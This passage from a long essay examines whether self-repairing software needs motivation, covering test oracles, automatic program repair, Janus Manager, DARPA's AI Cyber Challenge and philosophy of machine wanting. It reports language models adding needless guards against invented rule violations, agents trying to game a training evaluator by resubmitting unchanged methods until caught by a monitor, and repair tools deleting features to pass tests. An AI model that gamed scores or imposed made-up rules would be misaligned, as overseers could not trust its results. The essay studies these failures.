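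Even a specification can be wrong. Gabriel and Goldman cite Tandem Computers, which built machines meant to keep running through failures and traced many failures to faulty specifications. They call specifications "always incomplete and often just plain wrong". They also say that some errors aren't worth fixing. In a video player, an error in the code that finds the file's basic information can prevent playback, while an error in the code that draws the picture usually just makes it look worse. They suggest that a system would ideally choose which errors to fix by how much pain they cause its users. Complaints would then help determine which errors matter most as well as what counts as an error, though they only cover harm that users notice.

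### The oracle problem

Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether an output is correct. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one that is both reliable and automatic. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978 and give it a formal definition. An oracle *D* is a partial function that takes a record *a* of what a tester did to a program and what the program did in response, and returns true or false. "Partial" means that *D* may give no verdict on some records. They compare *D* with the ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that is always right:

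- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that everything it accepts is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it accepts everything correct.

An oracle that accepts any run without a crash is unsound, because it accepts the false zero. If an error is the right response to an empty list, it is also incomplete. The three original tests give correct verdicts, but only on three lists. Barr and colleagues note that nobody can know the ground truth except in trivial cases, so in practice people choose among imperfect oracles.

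Barr and colleagues classified 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles based on a formal specification and 245 with oracles derived from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 dealt with obvious faults such as crashes, and 56 with how to manage without an automatic oracle. Most of the research therefore assumed that testers had a specification or could derive an oracle, but Barr and colleagues say that most testers in industry have neither and must check results by hand.

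Language models can write tests quickly, but *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews evidence that such tests tend to capture what the code does, not what its programmers intended. Some older test generators did this by design, because they assumed the current code was correct. A model that reads the patched `mean` could easily write a test requiring 0 for an empty list. That test would pass and exercise the faulty line, so it would score well on the usual measures of test quality.

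The defects a test can reveal depend on where its expected answer came from. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, therefore separates an oracle's source from its form. The line `mean([]) == 0` might come from a customer's requirement or from running the function and copying the result. The tests would look identical, but only the one based on the requirement could reveal that the function had departed from it.

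Models do better when someone states the requirement. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment on ten real bugs in a Java library. Five language models wrote test oracles from plain-language requirements without seeing the code, and the oracles' verdicts agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test. This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote each requirement by comparing the faulty code with its corrected version, so they already knew what was wrong. A program looking for its own unknown faults would not have that knowledge.

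Another approach is to run two independent versions of a program and look for differences in their results. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out that someone still has to sort through the differences, and that the conclusions depend on how reliable the comparison program is. If one version of `mean` returns 0 for an empty list and another raises an error, the comparison shows that they differ but not which is right. Agreement can also mislead. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes tests whose expected results are consistent but worthless, because the input lies outside what the program is specified to handle.

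### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People sometimes cite this result as a reason why software can't check itself.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it returns the right average for every non-empty list of numbers. If one existed, it could also be used to determine whether any program *P* finishes. We could build a program *Q* that first runs *P*, throws away the result, and then averages its list correctly. *Q* would return the right average for every list exactly when *P* finishes, so checking *Q* would reveal whether *P* finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

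The theorem leaves plenty of room for self-repair. It concerns a single method that gives a correct yes or no for all programs, so it doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" or a proof about one particular program. Finding a fault is also easier than proving that none exists, since one input with a wrong output is enough. The limit applies equally to algorithms that inspect other programs, so it gives no special reason to doubt self-inspection.

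The theorem also assumes that the property to be checked has already been specified. Even with a perfect checker, someone would have to decide whether an empty list should produce an error or a zero, so the oracle problem is usually the more pressing obstacle to self-repair.

### From autonomic computing to automatic patches

Engineers have built self-maintaining systems for decades, mostly by restricting what counts as a failure. In 2001, IBM began promoting "autonomic computing" because large installations were becoming too complex for people to manage by hand. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heart rate without conscious effort.

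The usual design is a loop with four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Suppose administrators want a website to respond within half a second. The monitoring step records response times of two seconds. The analysis step compares this with the target and finds a problem. The planning step selects a remedy, such as starting another server, and the execution step carries it out. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system. The loop runs without further instructions, but the administrators set the half-second target.

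Most remedies of this kind leave the code unchanged. If a program slowly fills the memory, restarting it restores service but does not remove the fault. Gabriel and Goldman also acknowledge that the tests and repair they propose can correct the effects of a bug, but that the bug stays in the code until developers fix it.

Gabriel and Goldman's historical example is garbage collection, in which a system reclaims memory that a program no longer uses. When John McCarthy was designing the programming language Lisp in 1958, he didn't want to clutter elegant programs with instructions for releasing memory. The first Lisp implementers let programs run out of memory and then cleaned up automatically. This works well partly because the failure is easy to detect, since it occurs when the program requests memory and none is available. The repair code is also separate from the code that causes the trouble.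 Gabriel and Goldman warn that if both parts have to implement the same difficult algorithm, they may contain the same errors. For other faults, they would rely on the program's continual self-tests, to which users could add tests based on their own way of working, so developers and users would decide what counts as a failure.

GenProg, a research system from around 2010, changed the code itself. According to *Genetic Improvement* (Brownlee, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2024), it gave extra weight to lines that ran only in failing tests, then deleted, copied or replaced code there. It scored each variant by the number of tests it passed and kept varying the better ones. GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each.

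Later checks were much less favourable. Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT examined the patches in 2015 and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs. Most of the reported patches removed functionality. If a test fails because of a faulty feature, and no test requires the feature to work, deleting it is a quick way to pass. Some patches didn't properly pass the original tests, because the scripts that ran the tests contained errors.

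Brownlee and colleagues also cite a 2015 paper by Smith and colleagues, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, which tested patches on cases that the repair tools had not used. Patches often failed these cases, and some broke behaviour that had worked before. This is overfitting, in which a solution fits the examples used to find it but fails on others, as the patched `mean` does. The people who wrote the tests had decided what counted as a failure, but their tests left out much of what the programs were meant to do.

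### Janus Manager

Janus Manager is unusual among self-repairing programs because an ordinary organisation used it for daily work. More than 40 employees at a vocational rehabilitation centre in Reykjavik used it for records, scheduling and reports. *Fixing Bugs in Your Sleep* (Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program began working on its own bugs at night in September 2016. The software had grown quickly, and its small development team was spending much of its time on repairs.

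Each repair began with an exception, an error that interrupts a program's normal run. Whenever a user's input caused an exception the developers had not planned for, the software logged the input and the exception's type and location. Each night, after the last user had logged off, a routine merged duplicate entries in the log and handled the most frequent errors first (one bug had interrupted users 36 times).

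For each bug, the routine made small random changes to the input, such as adding 1 to a number or altering the format of a date. It kept the variants that caused the same exception and turned them into tests. Then it generated 50 lists of code edits at a time and scored each list by how many old and new tests the edited program passed. The search stopped when a version passed every test, or shortly before staff arrived in the morning. The developers then received a report with suggested fixes, which they could accept, change or discard.

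In the first six months, the system found and fixed 22 bugs, and Haraldsson and colleagues estimate that it roughly halved maintenance costs. They report that the developers accepted 14 of the fixes as proposed, removed redundant edits from four, and made small changes to the other four. The search produced fixes that needed little or no editing, but a person still made the final decision about each one.

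One fix closely resembles the patch to `mean`. A function that looked for free meeting rooms failed when a user left out the time of day. The accepted repair caught the error and used eight o'clock instead, a sensible default because the original code already used it when the request had no time field. But the repaired code, as printed, also changes a mistyped time to eight o'clock without warning. A test that only checks for exceptions would pass in both cases, even though the second hides a mistake.

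Haraldsson and colleagues warn that their tests could give developers false confidence, because the tests count any output as correct if the program raises no exception. They rely on the developers' review to catch bad repairs. They also report that nobody found any other bugs in released versions during the six months, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that a wrong figure in a report would not have appeared in the log.

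*Computers will soon be able to fix themselves* (Haraldsson, Brownlee and Woodward, 2017), a popular article about the same system, describes office workers reporting the bugs. In the fuller account, the workers only had to run into a bug, and the software recorded the details. The developers had decided in advance that an unplanned exception counted as a failure, so a log and a nightly routine were enough to start the repairs. *Genetic Improvement @ ICSE 2020* (2020) names Janus Manager alongside Facebook's SapFix, another such system in use.

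### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic detection and repair on a larger scale in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with conventional tools for analysing code. The systems had to find and patch security vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software without human help.

The organisers had planted many of the vulnerabilities. A system could prove it had found a vulnerability by supplying an input that set off an automatic check, such as one that detects a program writing outside its allotted memory. A patch had to stop that input from setting off the check while keeping the software working. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 that the organisers had not planted.

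The 18 faults that nobody had described in advance are the more interesting result for self-repair, because general rules about safe behaviour were enough to expose them. The organisers still decided what counted as a failure, both by planting faults and by choosing the checks. Some rules, such as one against writing outside allocated memory, apply to almost any program. But a program that shows one customer another customer's bill may break no such rule, and a system can detect that fault only if it has some information about who should see which bill.

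### Whether language models notice their own errors

When no test exists, a language model could perhaps read its own work and judge whether it makes sense. Early results were poor. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell after the review. A model without outside feedback can change right answers as well as wrong ones, so more review doesn't necessarily help.

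Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) separated the ability to correct an error from the tendency to do so by placing the same errors either in a user's message or in what appeared to be the model's own earlier output. On average, 14 models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors presented as their own, even though they could correct the same errors when they were presented as a user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89%.

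These studies used older models, and Tsui suggested that the blind spot came from training text that rarely shows people correcting themselves. Models trained on whether their final answers are correct get more practice at correcting themselves, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. The ELITE agent, which improved itself without using test scores, supports this, but showing that its changes were improvements required human-written benchmarks.

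In Huang's and Tsui's studies, the researchers knew the right answers and decided what counted as an error. Open-ended software may have no right answer to check against. For example, a model could recognise that dividing by zero is a common mistake but have no way to infer what a weather page should show when there are no readings.

### Repairs for failures that never happened

A program can also make the opposite mistake and find a defect where there is none. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in language models that were choosing improvements to a game-playing agent's harness. Each model read records of a simple board game in which every move was labelled legal or illegal. It could then switch on any of four add-ons, including one that blocked a "special-rule violation". That add-on blocked only illegal castling moves, which could not occur in the game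 unless the researchers inserted one by hand.

Five models completed a total of 60 runs on each set of records. When the researchers inserted illegal castling moves, the models switched on the guard in all 60 runs. When the records contained only legal moves with no noticeable pattern, they never switched it on. But when the legal moves included some repeated squares, the models switched it on in 15 of the 60 runs and cited violations that had not happened. Repeating a position matters in chess, but this game had no rule about it.

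Three conditions had to coincide for this to happen when a model made a single proposal:

- The instructions presumed failure, by telling the model that it was looking at "failing games".
- Nothing in the material said that the list of rules was complete.
- The pattern resembled a rule from a familiar game.

Removing any one of these eliminated the false repairs. With neutral instructions, or with a sentence saying that the rules were complete, the count fell from 15 to 0 out of 60. Patterns that resembled no familiar rule produced none in 180 runs. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models produced none. The experiment shows that the mistake is possible and what can prevent it, but not how common it is in real software.

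The needless guard is hard to remove because it does no measurable harm. The score is the share of games without a failure after the repair, so on records with no failures it is 1 whatever the model does, even if it does nothing. Wang and colleagues tried three acceptance rules over four rounds of editing, in a loop that could add guards but never remove them. The first rule accepted any change that didn't lower the score, and it admitted the guard in 11 of 60 runs. The second, like the rule in the leap-year program, required a higher score. Tested on records with some real failures, it admitted the guard in two of 60 runs because the guard came bundled with useful repairs. The third accepted a guard only if it prevented a confirmed failure. It never admitted the needless guard but still accepted the real repairs.

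False repairs can accumulate even at a low rate. Under the most lenient rule, Wang and colleagues found that the guard entered the code at a rate *q* of about 0.05 per round. If that rate stays constant and nothing removes the guard, the chance of having it after *k* rounds is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*, or about 19% after four rounds and 64% after 20. When the researchers let a model review what it had built, it removed the guard 88% of the time, so a regular chance to delete code helps.

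Here the researchers' code could decide exactly what counted as a failure because they had designed the game. Most software has no such check. The models also had a clear instruction to remove failures, and in the single-proposal test that instruction was part of the cause. Evidently, pushing a program harder to find faults can make it worse at judging whether any exist.

### Repairing the behaviour of language models

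Some recent agents repair the trained behaviour of models instead of ordinary code. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten unwanted behaviours in smaller models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and revealing private information. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the target model for about half an hour at a time, and received scores from a separate evaluator.

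People had chosen the ten failures and three to five benchmarks for each. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third scores zero, though its ordinary average would be 53%. This was meant to reward a real change in behaviour over a trick that works on one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

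For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled, usually within a working day. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

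In one trial that came closer to self-repair, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model from the same developer, Anthropic. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training process. This suggests that one generation of models could do much of the repair work on the next, at least for the ten failures the audit measured.

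It doesn't show that the agents could have found those failures unaided. Chen and colleagues say that without benchmarks the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against", and that new or rare failures may have no benchmarks. They propose automating part of the search, for example by training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. They also suggest a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation. The tool would save a great deal of work, but someone or something would still have to notice the first examples.

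### How much of the problem is detection

Most of what looks like missing motivation in software is a failure to detect defects. Without tests, the `mean` function has no signal that distinguishes it from a correct program, so it may seem indifferent to its fault. When a clear signal exists, little else may be needed. Janus Manager's developers treated unplanned exceptions as failures, and the end of the working day triggered the repairs.

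Defects can be hard to detect for two reasons. Sometimes a suitable standard exists but the program hasn't applied it, as with the 18 unplanted vulnerabilities in DARPA's contest. Better tools and more computing can help there. In other cases, such as the average of an empty list, nobody has settled what the program should do, and people must first decide what they want. A stronger drive to repair things would not settle that, and the phantom guardrails suggest that such a drive could lead to repairs nobody needs.

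Good standards solve only part of the problem, because looking for evidence takes effort. A program could have tried `mean([])` long before the sensor failed, or asked its users what they wanted to see on a day without readings. Something has to make it run such checks, decide which faults to pursue first, and stop when further searching isn't worthwhile. Tsui's models could correct many of their own errors but didn't do so until they received a one-word prompt. The second premise is therefore partly right, in that self-repair needs something to start and direct the search for defects. For known kinds of fault, a schedule and a budget set by people can do this.

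## What it means for a program to want something

Few people would say that a program that repairs itself on a schedule wants to be correct. Whether the second premise is true, that self-repair needs motivation, depends on how much "motivation" includes. In a machine, the word can mean any of four things:

1. a trigger or standing instruction that starts an activity
2. an objective that selects among possible actions
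3. a drive, which the system computes from its own state and acts on
4. a felt desire, which is an experience of wanting something

### What each would add to the leap-year program

The leap-year program has a `repair` routine that nothing calls. The smallest addition is a trigger, such as a line that runs `repair` at two o'clock every morning. With 1900 in the table, the program would correct its rule on the first night. It would then keep checking the same four years every night and never check any others.

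The program already has a narrow objective, because `score` selects which candidate rule to install. With a wider objective, it could also decide whether to look for faults at all by weighing a check's expected benefit against the time it takes, which a timer alone can't do. Suppose the aim is to give users as many right answers as possible, and looking up a new year in an almanac takes as long as answering two questions. If the program estimates a 5% chance of exposing a fault that would spoil 100 later answers, the check would save five answers on average, so it should come first. After several checks that find nothing, the chance might fall to 1%. Another check would then save one answer on average but take the time of two, so the program should go back to answering questions.

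A drive would start the search from something inside the program. Suppose nobody put 1900 in the table, so the faulty rule scores 3 out of 3. When a user asks about a year, the program could measure its distance from the nearest year in the table and check the almanac if the gap is more than 50 years. A question about 1900 would trigger this check and reveal the error. The program's designers would still have chosen the almanac and the 50-year limit. Drives of this kind usually reward individual actions, whereas *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that writes whole tasks for itself in ordinary language.

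A felt desire would be an experience, such as being bothered by a wrong answer. Nobody knows what code would add one, and nothing in the detector, proposer, evaluator or acceptance rule seems to require it. The word "drive" can hide the difference between feeling a desire and acting toward a goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that the word suggests a psychological tug, though people normally file tax returns to avoid trouble, without needing a "drive" to do so.

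### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) proposed a way to talk about what machines want without first settling whether they feel anything. He compared three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. An opponent could calculate it from the machine's physical state, or work through the program on the assumption that everything functions as designed, but the best chess programs had already become too complex for either method to be practical. The opponent does better to assume that the machine will make the most sensible move, given the goal of winning and the position on the board.

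Dennett called this third approach the intentional stance. It treats the machine as having beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behavior well. The predictions are the same if one replaces "desire" with a more cautious word, and they don't depend on whether the machine is conscious.

One objection is that anything would then have desires. A lectern stays where it is, so perhaps it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replied that this story adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put.

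A harder objection is that desires would exist only for observers who know too little. Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics could predict people without referring to desires, much as an engineer can predict a thermostat. Dennett answered that the Martians would still miss something real. They could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares, but they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had much the same effect on the market.

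Dennett was also willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought this went too far. He would allow talk of wants only where it unites behaviour that no simpler description unites. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, that one rule covers its behaviour, and there is no reason to add that the creature wants food. If an animal responds to many different signals in many different ways, and its responses have in common only that each is likely to bring it food, no such rule covers them all, and it makes sense to say that the animal wants food. A thermostat is like the sea creature, because one rule covers what it does.

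Dennett had already argued that there is "no magic moment" when a thermostat acquires a real picture of the world. It might be improved so that it could see people shivering, knew that Winnipeg is cold in December, bought fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checked for draughts. Each addition would make it harder to reuse for another job, such as regulating the water in a tank, and so would give more reason to say that its internal states are about heating this room. Bennett agrees that this is a matter of degree, though he thinks some things are too simple to be on the scale at all. The two therefore disagree more about thermostats than about complicated systems, for which Bennett's condition gives a usable test.

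### Five cases

There is no evidence of felt desire in any of these cases, but they differ in the other senses.

| Case | What starts it | What selects its actions | Does "it wants" improve predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | One fixed rule | Hardly |
| Nightly repair job | The clock | Test results, among possible fixes only | Hardly |
| Chess program | The opponent's move | The goal of winning | Yes, within the game |
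| Agent told once to "keep yourself working" | The instruction and the loop that runs the agent | The goal of staying in working order | Yes, if its repairs are varied enough |
| Agent that drops a task to repair itself | A fault | Depends on why it stopped | Depends on why it stopped |

The nightly job is like the alarm clock in Dennett's example, whose owner can tell when it will ring without knowing how it works or what it might want. Janus Manager's routine did not weigh repairs against other uses of the night. If the developers had made it start whenever the error log reached a certain length, it would have had a drive in the third sense, which a very simple mechanism can evidently satisfy.

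The chess program pursues a goal much more skilfully, but its goal covers only the board. If a bug made it misjudge endgames, it would keep losing them, because no chess move can fix the bug. So a program can be good at pursuing a goal without having any concern for its own upkeep.

An agent given only the instruction "keep yourself working" meets the broad definition of artificial motivation, since it continues without a new instruction. Its goal came from a person, but according to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer or, metaphorically, from nature, and agents are the systems that can develop further goals. A capuchin monkey starts with the goal of finding food and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. The software agent might similarly start reading its logs or asking users about errors.

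Bennett's condition helps distinguish two versions of this agent. One version restarts after every error, so a single rule describes its behaviour. The other renews an expired password one day and rewrites a tool the next because a website has changed its format. These two responses have little in common except that both keep the agent working.

An agent seems most to have a will of its own when it abandons its assigned task to repair itself. But the cause could be a simple trigger, such as a rule in the harness that starts a diagnosis after two failed tool calls. The repair could also serve the task, much as Exo's early tool-building in RuneScape later made up for the effort it took. An experimenter could test for a separate motive by planting a fault that doesn't affect the task and varying how urgent the task is. An agent with a fixed rule would respond the same way each time. If the agent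 instead sometimes fixes the harmless fault but puts it off when the task is urgent, it is giving its own condition some weight.

### Whether a capable program would stall

Ed Boyden, who describes himself as a brain engineer, came close to defending the second premise in MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009). He was responding to people who expected each generation of intelligent machines to design a more intelligent one. He argued that without the right motivation, this process "might quickly sputter out". In his example, a very intelligent machine might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing a better machine is pointless, and play video games instead.

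Boyden concluded that designers would need "motivation amplification", so that the desire to continue survives each increase in intelligence. He also thought that a more intelligent machine might get distracted from its goal by all the possibilities it sees, or find activities that satisfy a motive without achieving its purpose. Repeating a process does not always produce endless growth. If the rule is "halve the number and add 1", then 10 becomes 6, then 4, then 3, and the results approach 2, which is called a fixed point because the rule leaves it unchanged. Boyden feared that a society could settle at a fixed point like this, with people watching videos forever.

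The main weakness in the argument is the assumption that a machine will continue only if it feels inclined to, when ordinary software continues because something runs it again. Half the generations in the ELITE run changed nothing, so self-improvement can stall even while the process driving it keeps running.

Language models don't seem to idle by default either. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each in a loop with memory and no assigned task. Each run lasted ten cycles, and all 18 produced sustained activity. In seven runs the model carried out projects, in four it experimented on its own thinking, and in seven it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

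In one of the project runs, OpenAI's o3 devised a variant of an algorithm based on ants' scent trails and wrote a simulation to test it. It had no way to run the code, so it worked through the steps in text and found four bugs, including a possible division by zero. Nobody had asked it to look for bugs, but the ones it found were in a program it had just written, not in its own harness.

The loop and its prompt also drove much of the activity. Software called the model again after each cycle, and the prompt described the model as designed for "continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and architecture, not real self-awareness. The results are evidence against the idea that a clever machine does nothing without a grand purpose, but they don't show that a model would start on its own or keep going for long.

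A more modest version of Boyden's argument is that a system may not make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this separately from ability. They calculated

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is what the model could achieve by fully using the abilities it shows on smaller tasks. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres high, and the model's measuring skill should allow 18. If it builds one of 17 centimetres, its goal-directedness is 2/3.

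One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that the model could repeat. Most models could estimate a single block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but in the larger task they often took too few measurements to know which blocks were tallest. Prompts intended to motivate them helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the difference between having an ability and using it matters for self-repair, because an agent that can find a fault could still stop looking too soon.

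### Tendencies without motivations

One could also deny that a system needs motivations at all. A neural network might do certain things with high probability without having any reason to. The phantom guardrails look like an example, since a small change to the prompt removed them. On this view, a model could have a strong tendency to repair code without wanting anything.

If "motivation" covers any goal that people have programmed into a system, a reliable tendency to reach some result may be close enough, whether or not pleasure or pain lies behind it. Training may also favour tendencies that fit together as the pursuit of a goal. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* examines how far a system with a given motive would cause training to select that motive. One can often work this out without predicting the system's particular actions, which is a good reason to talk about motives.

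But this shortcut doesn't always work. Redwood Research notes that for some motives the answer depends on how the system pursues them. In those cases one has to go back to particular behaviour. One useful check for a repair program is to block its usual fix. If the program only tends to insert error handlers, it will probably stop, whereas a program with the objective of preventing the fault would look for another way to do it.

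### Whether intelligence supplies the goal

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence places almost no limit in principle on what its final goal could be, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent system might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on an island. The thesis therefore gives a reason to doubt that a program would see that it ought to repair itself just because it was intelligent enough.

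*The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that two equally smart systems might have different aims "or none at all". It quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Perhaps the most serious objection to the thesis is that a highly intelligent system might arrive at true beliefs about what is worth doing, and that those beliefs would move it to act. Bostrom first answers with David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without some desire. But the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough existing desire could outweigh the new beliefs, or a system could be excellent at planning without ever acquiring them.

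The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it would be easy to give a system any given goal. He also allows for limits in minds that can modify themselves, since an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Similarly, a program that gives no weight to its own upkeep might lose its abilities as the software around it changes. For the second premise, the thesis means that a program can get better at writing code without gaining a goal of self-repair, although a program with some other goal might have an instrumental reason to repair itself.

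### Whether self-repair needs a self

In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser (2014) asks for much more than an objective. He argues that AI researchers should have built a self that can improve its own intelligence instead of concentrating on problem-solving. Facts alone don't determine what a system ought to do next, so it also needs intentions. Today's programs get theirs from people, and Waser thinks these intentions fail when a system leaves the closed, fully specified world its makers had in mind. The empty list given to the `mean` function is a small example of this.

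Waser also wants this self to have moral emotions that it can't modify, because emotions such as guilt and shame often save people from greed and addiction. These emotions would act as unbreakable rules that can override calculation. It isn't clear from his description of their role that the system would have to feel anything.

His critics have worried mainly about safety. Waser had argued earlier that any intelligence with enough foresight would cooperate, because others eventually turn on those who don't. Fox and Shulman objected in 2010 that an AI might be too powerful for people to threaten. Waser replies that many diverse minds outperform a single immense one, so cooperation would eventually win anyway. He admits this is far from a consensus, and that a badly designed self could behave like a sociopath long enough to be a problem. The unmodifiable emotions are meant to prevent this,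 but he has only proposed them.

Self-repair probably doesn't need such a self either. The systems in DARPA's contest found vulnerabilities that no one had planted, using only goals and rules that people had given them. Waser could answer that memory safety is itself a well-specified world, and that the weather page is the real test. But a program with its own intentions would still have to learn what the page's users need from something other than those intentions.

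Bennett gives another reason to worry less about borrowed goals. He argues, against Dennett, that one can have good grounds for saying what an animal wants without knowing how it came to want it, because those grounds depend on how it behaves, or would behave, in different surroundings. If the same holds for machines, an agent that got its goal from a person's instruction could have that goal as fully as an agent whose goal arose in some other way.

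### The sense the second premise needs

If a trigger counts as motivation, the second premise is nearly trivial, because even a nightly backup has one.

If motivation has to be felt, the premise is contested, and the evidence so far is against it. Janus Manager fixed its own bugs, but nobody has suggested that having them bothered it. Anyone who holds that only conscious beings really want things would have to explain what feeling contributes to repair that an objective can't. Boyden and Waser don't explain this. Boyden needs machines that keep pursuing a goal, and Waser needs rules that a machine can't remove. Both requirements concern behaviour.

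The premise is most useful when motivation means an objective that gives some weight to the program's own condition. A program that looks for faults nobody has listed must divide its effort between searching, repairing and its ordinary work, so it needs some way to rank them. A drive could provide the ranking, but so could a sentence from a person, so the third sense is stronger than the premise requires. Janus Manager did not need such an objective because its developers had already set its priorities. They could have kept extending its list of checks, but someone would have had to revise the list whenever the software or its users' needs changed. With motivation defined this way, the premise is plausible for open-ended self-repair, though not for every kind. The third premise must then be that nobody can yet give software such an objective, which is much harder to defend than the claim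 that software has no feelings.

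## Drives built into a program

By the early 1980s, at least one program chose its own work, rated its ideas and revised some of its rules. That counts against the third premise, that nobody can yet supply the motivation. Researchers have since built several other kinds of drive, but most of them lead a program to learn new things, and it can learn a great deal without finding its own faults.

### Eurisko

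Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program he began in 1976 as the successor to AM. AM explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "study the inverse of an interesting function". Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM started from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, the share of good new concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it reached.

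Eurisko therefore treated a heuristic as one more concept, which other heuristics could examine, alter or delete. Each concept had a record of its properties, including a "worth" between 0 and 1,000. The record for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had two such numbers. One rated the weapon's usefulness in battle and fell from 500 to 100 as simulated fights showed that enough armour would stop the gun. The other rated the record's usefulness to Eurisko's research and fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little.

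Eurisko chose its work in three nested loops. It picked a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task from that topic's agenda, then a rule to apply to the task. Each task had a list of reasons for doing it, which determined its rating. Before starting the top task, Eurisko recalculated its rating, and if it had dropped below the next task's, the task went back into the agenda. Eurisko didn't need to recalculate the other ratings, because reasons often stopped applying while a task waited but new ones rarely appeared. A failed task usually returned to the agenda, along with new tasks that might make it possible.

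The program turned a user's request into a task with a very high rating, but another task on the agenda could still come first. Lenat's principle was that "the user can request but never demand". Once started, the program could run all night on tasks that its own rules had proposed, so it had artificial motivation in the broad sense.

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a game in which players design a space fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. The program simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into design rules. Most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's 96 ships were mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and they won the 1981 national tournament. A new fleet won in 1982 under changed rules. The design work took about 1,300 hours of computing. Each morning Lenat removed rules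 he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked, so the worth numbers partly reflected his judgement. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

### Rules that repaired rules

Eurisko spent some of its effort on its own faults. A rule called H12 had a good record, and another rule was to generalise anything that worked well, so Eurisko copied H12 and changed an "and" to an "or" in the copy's test for possible relevance. The copy passed this test much more often but was no more often truly relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed and tracked the results. One rule that lasted was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

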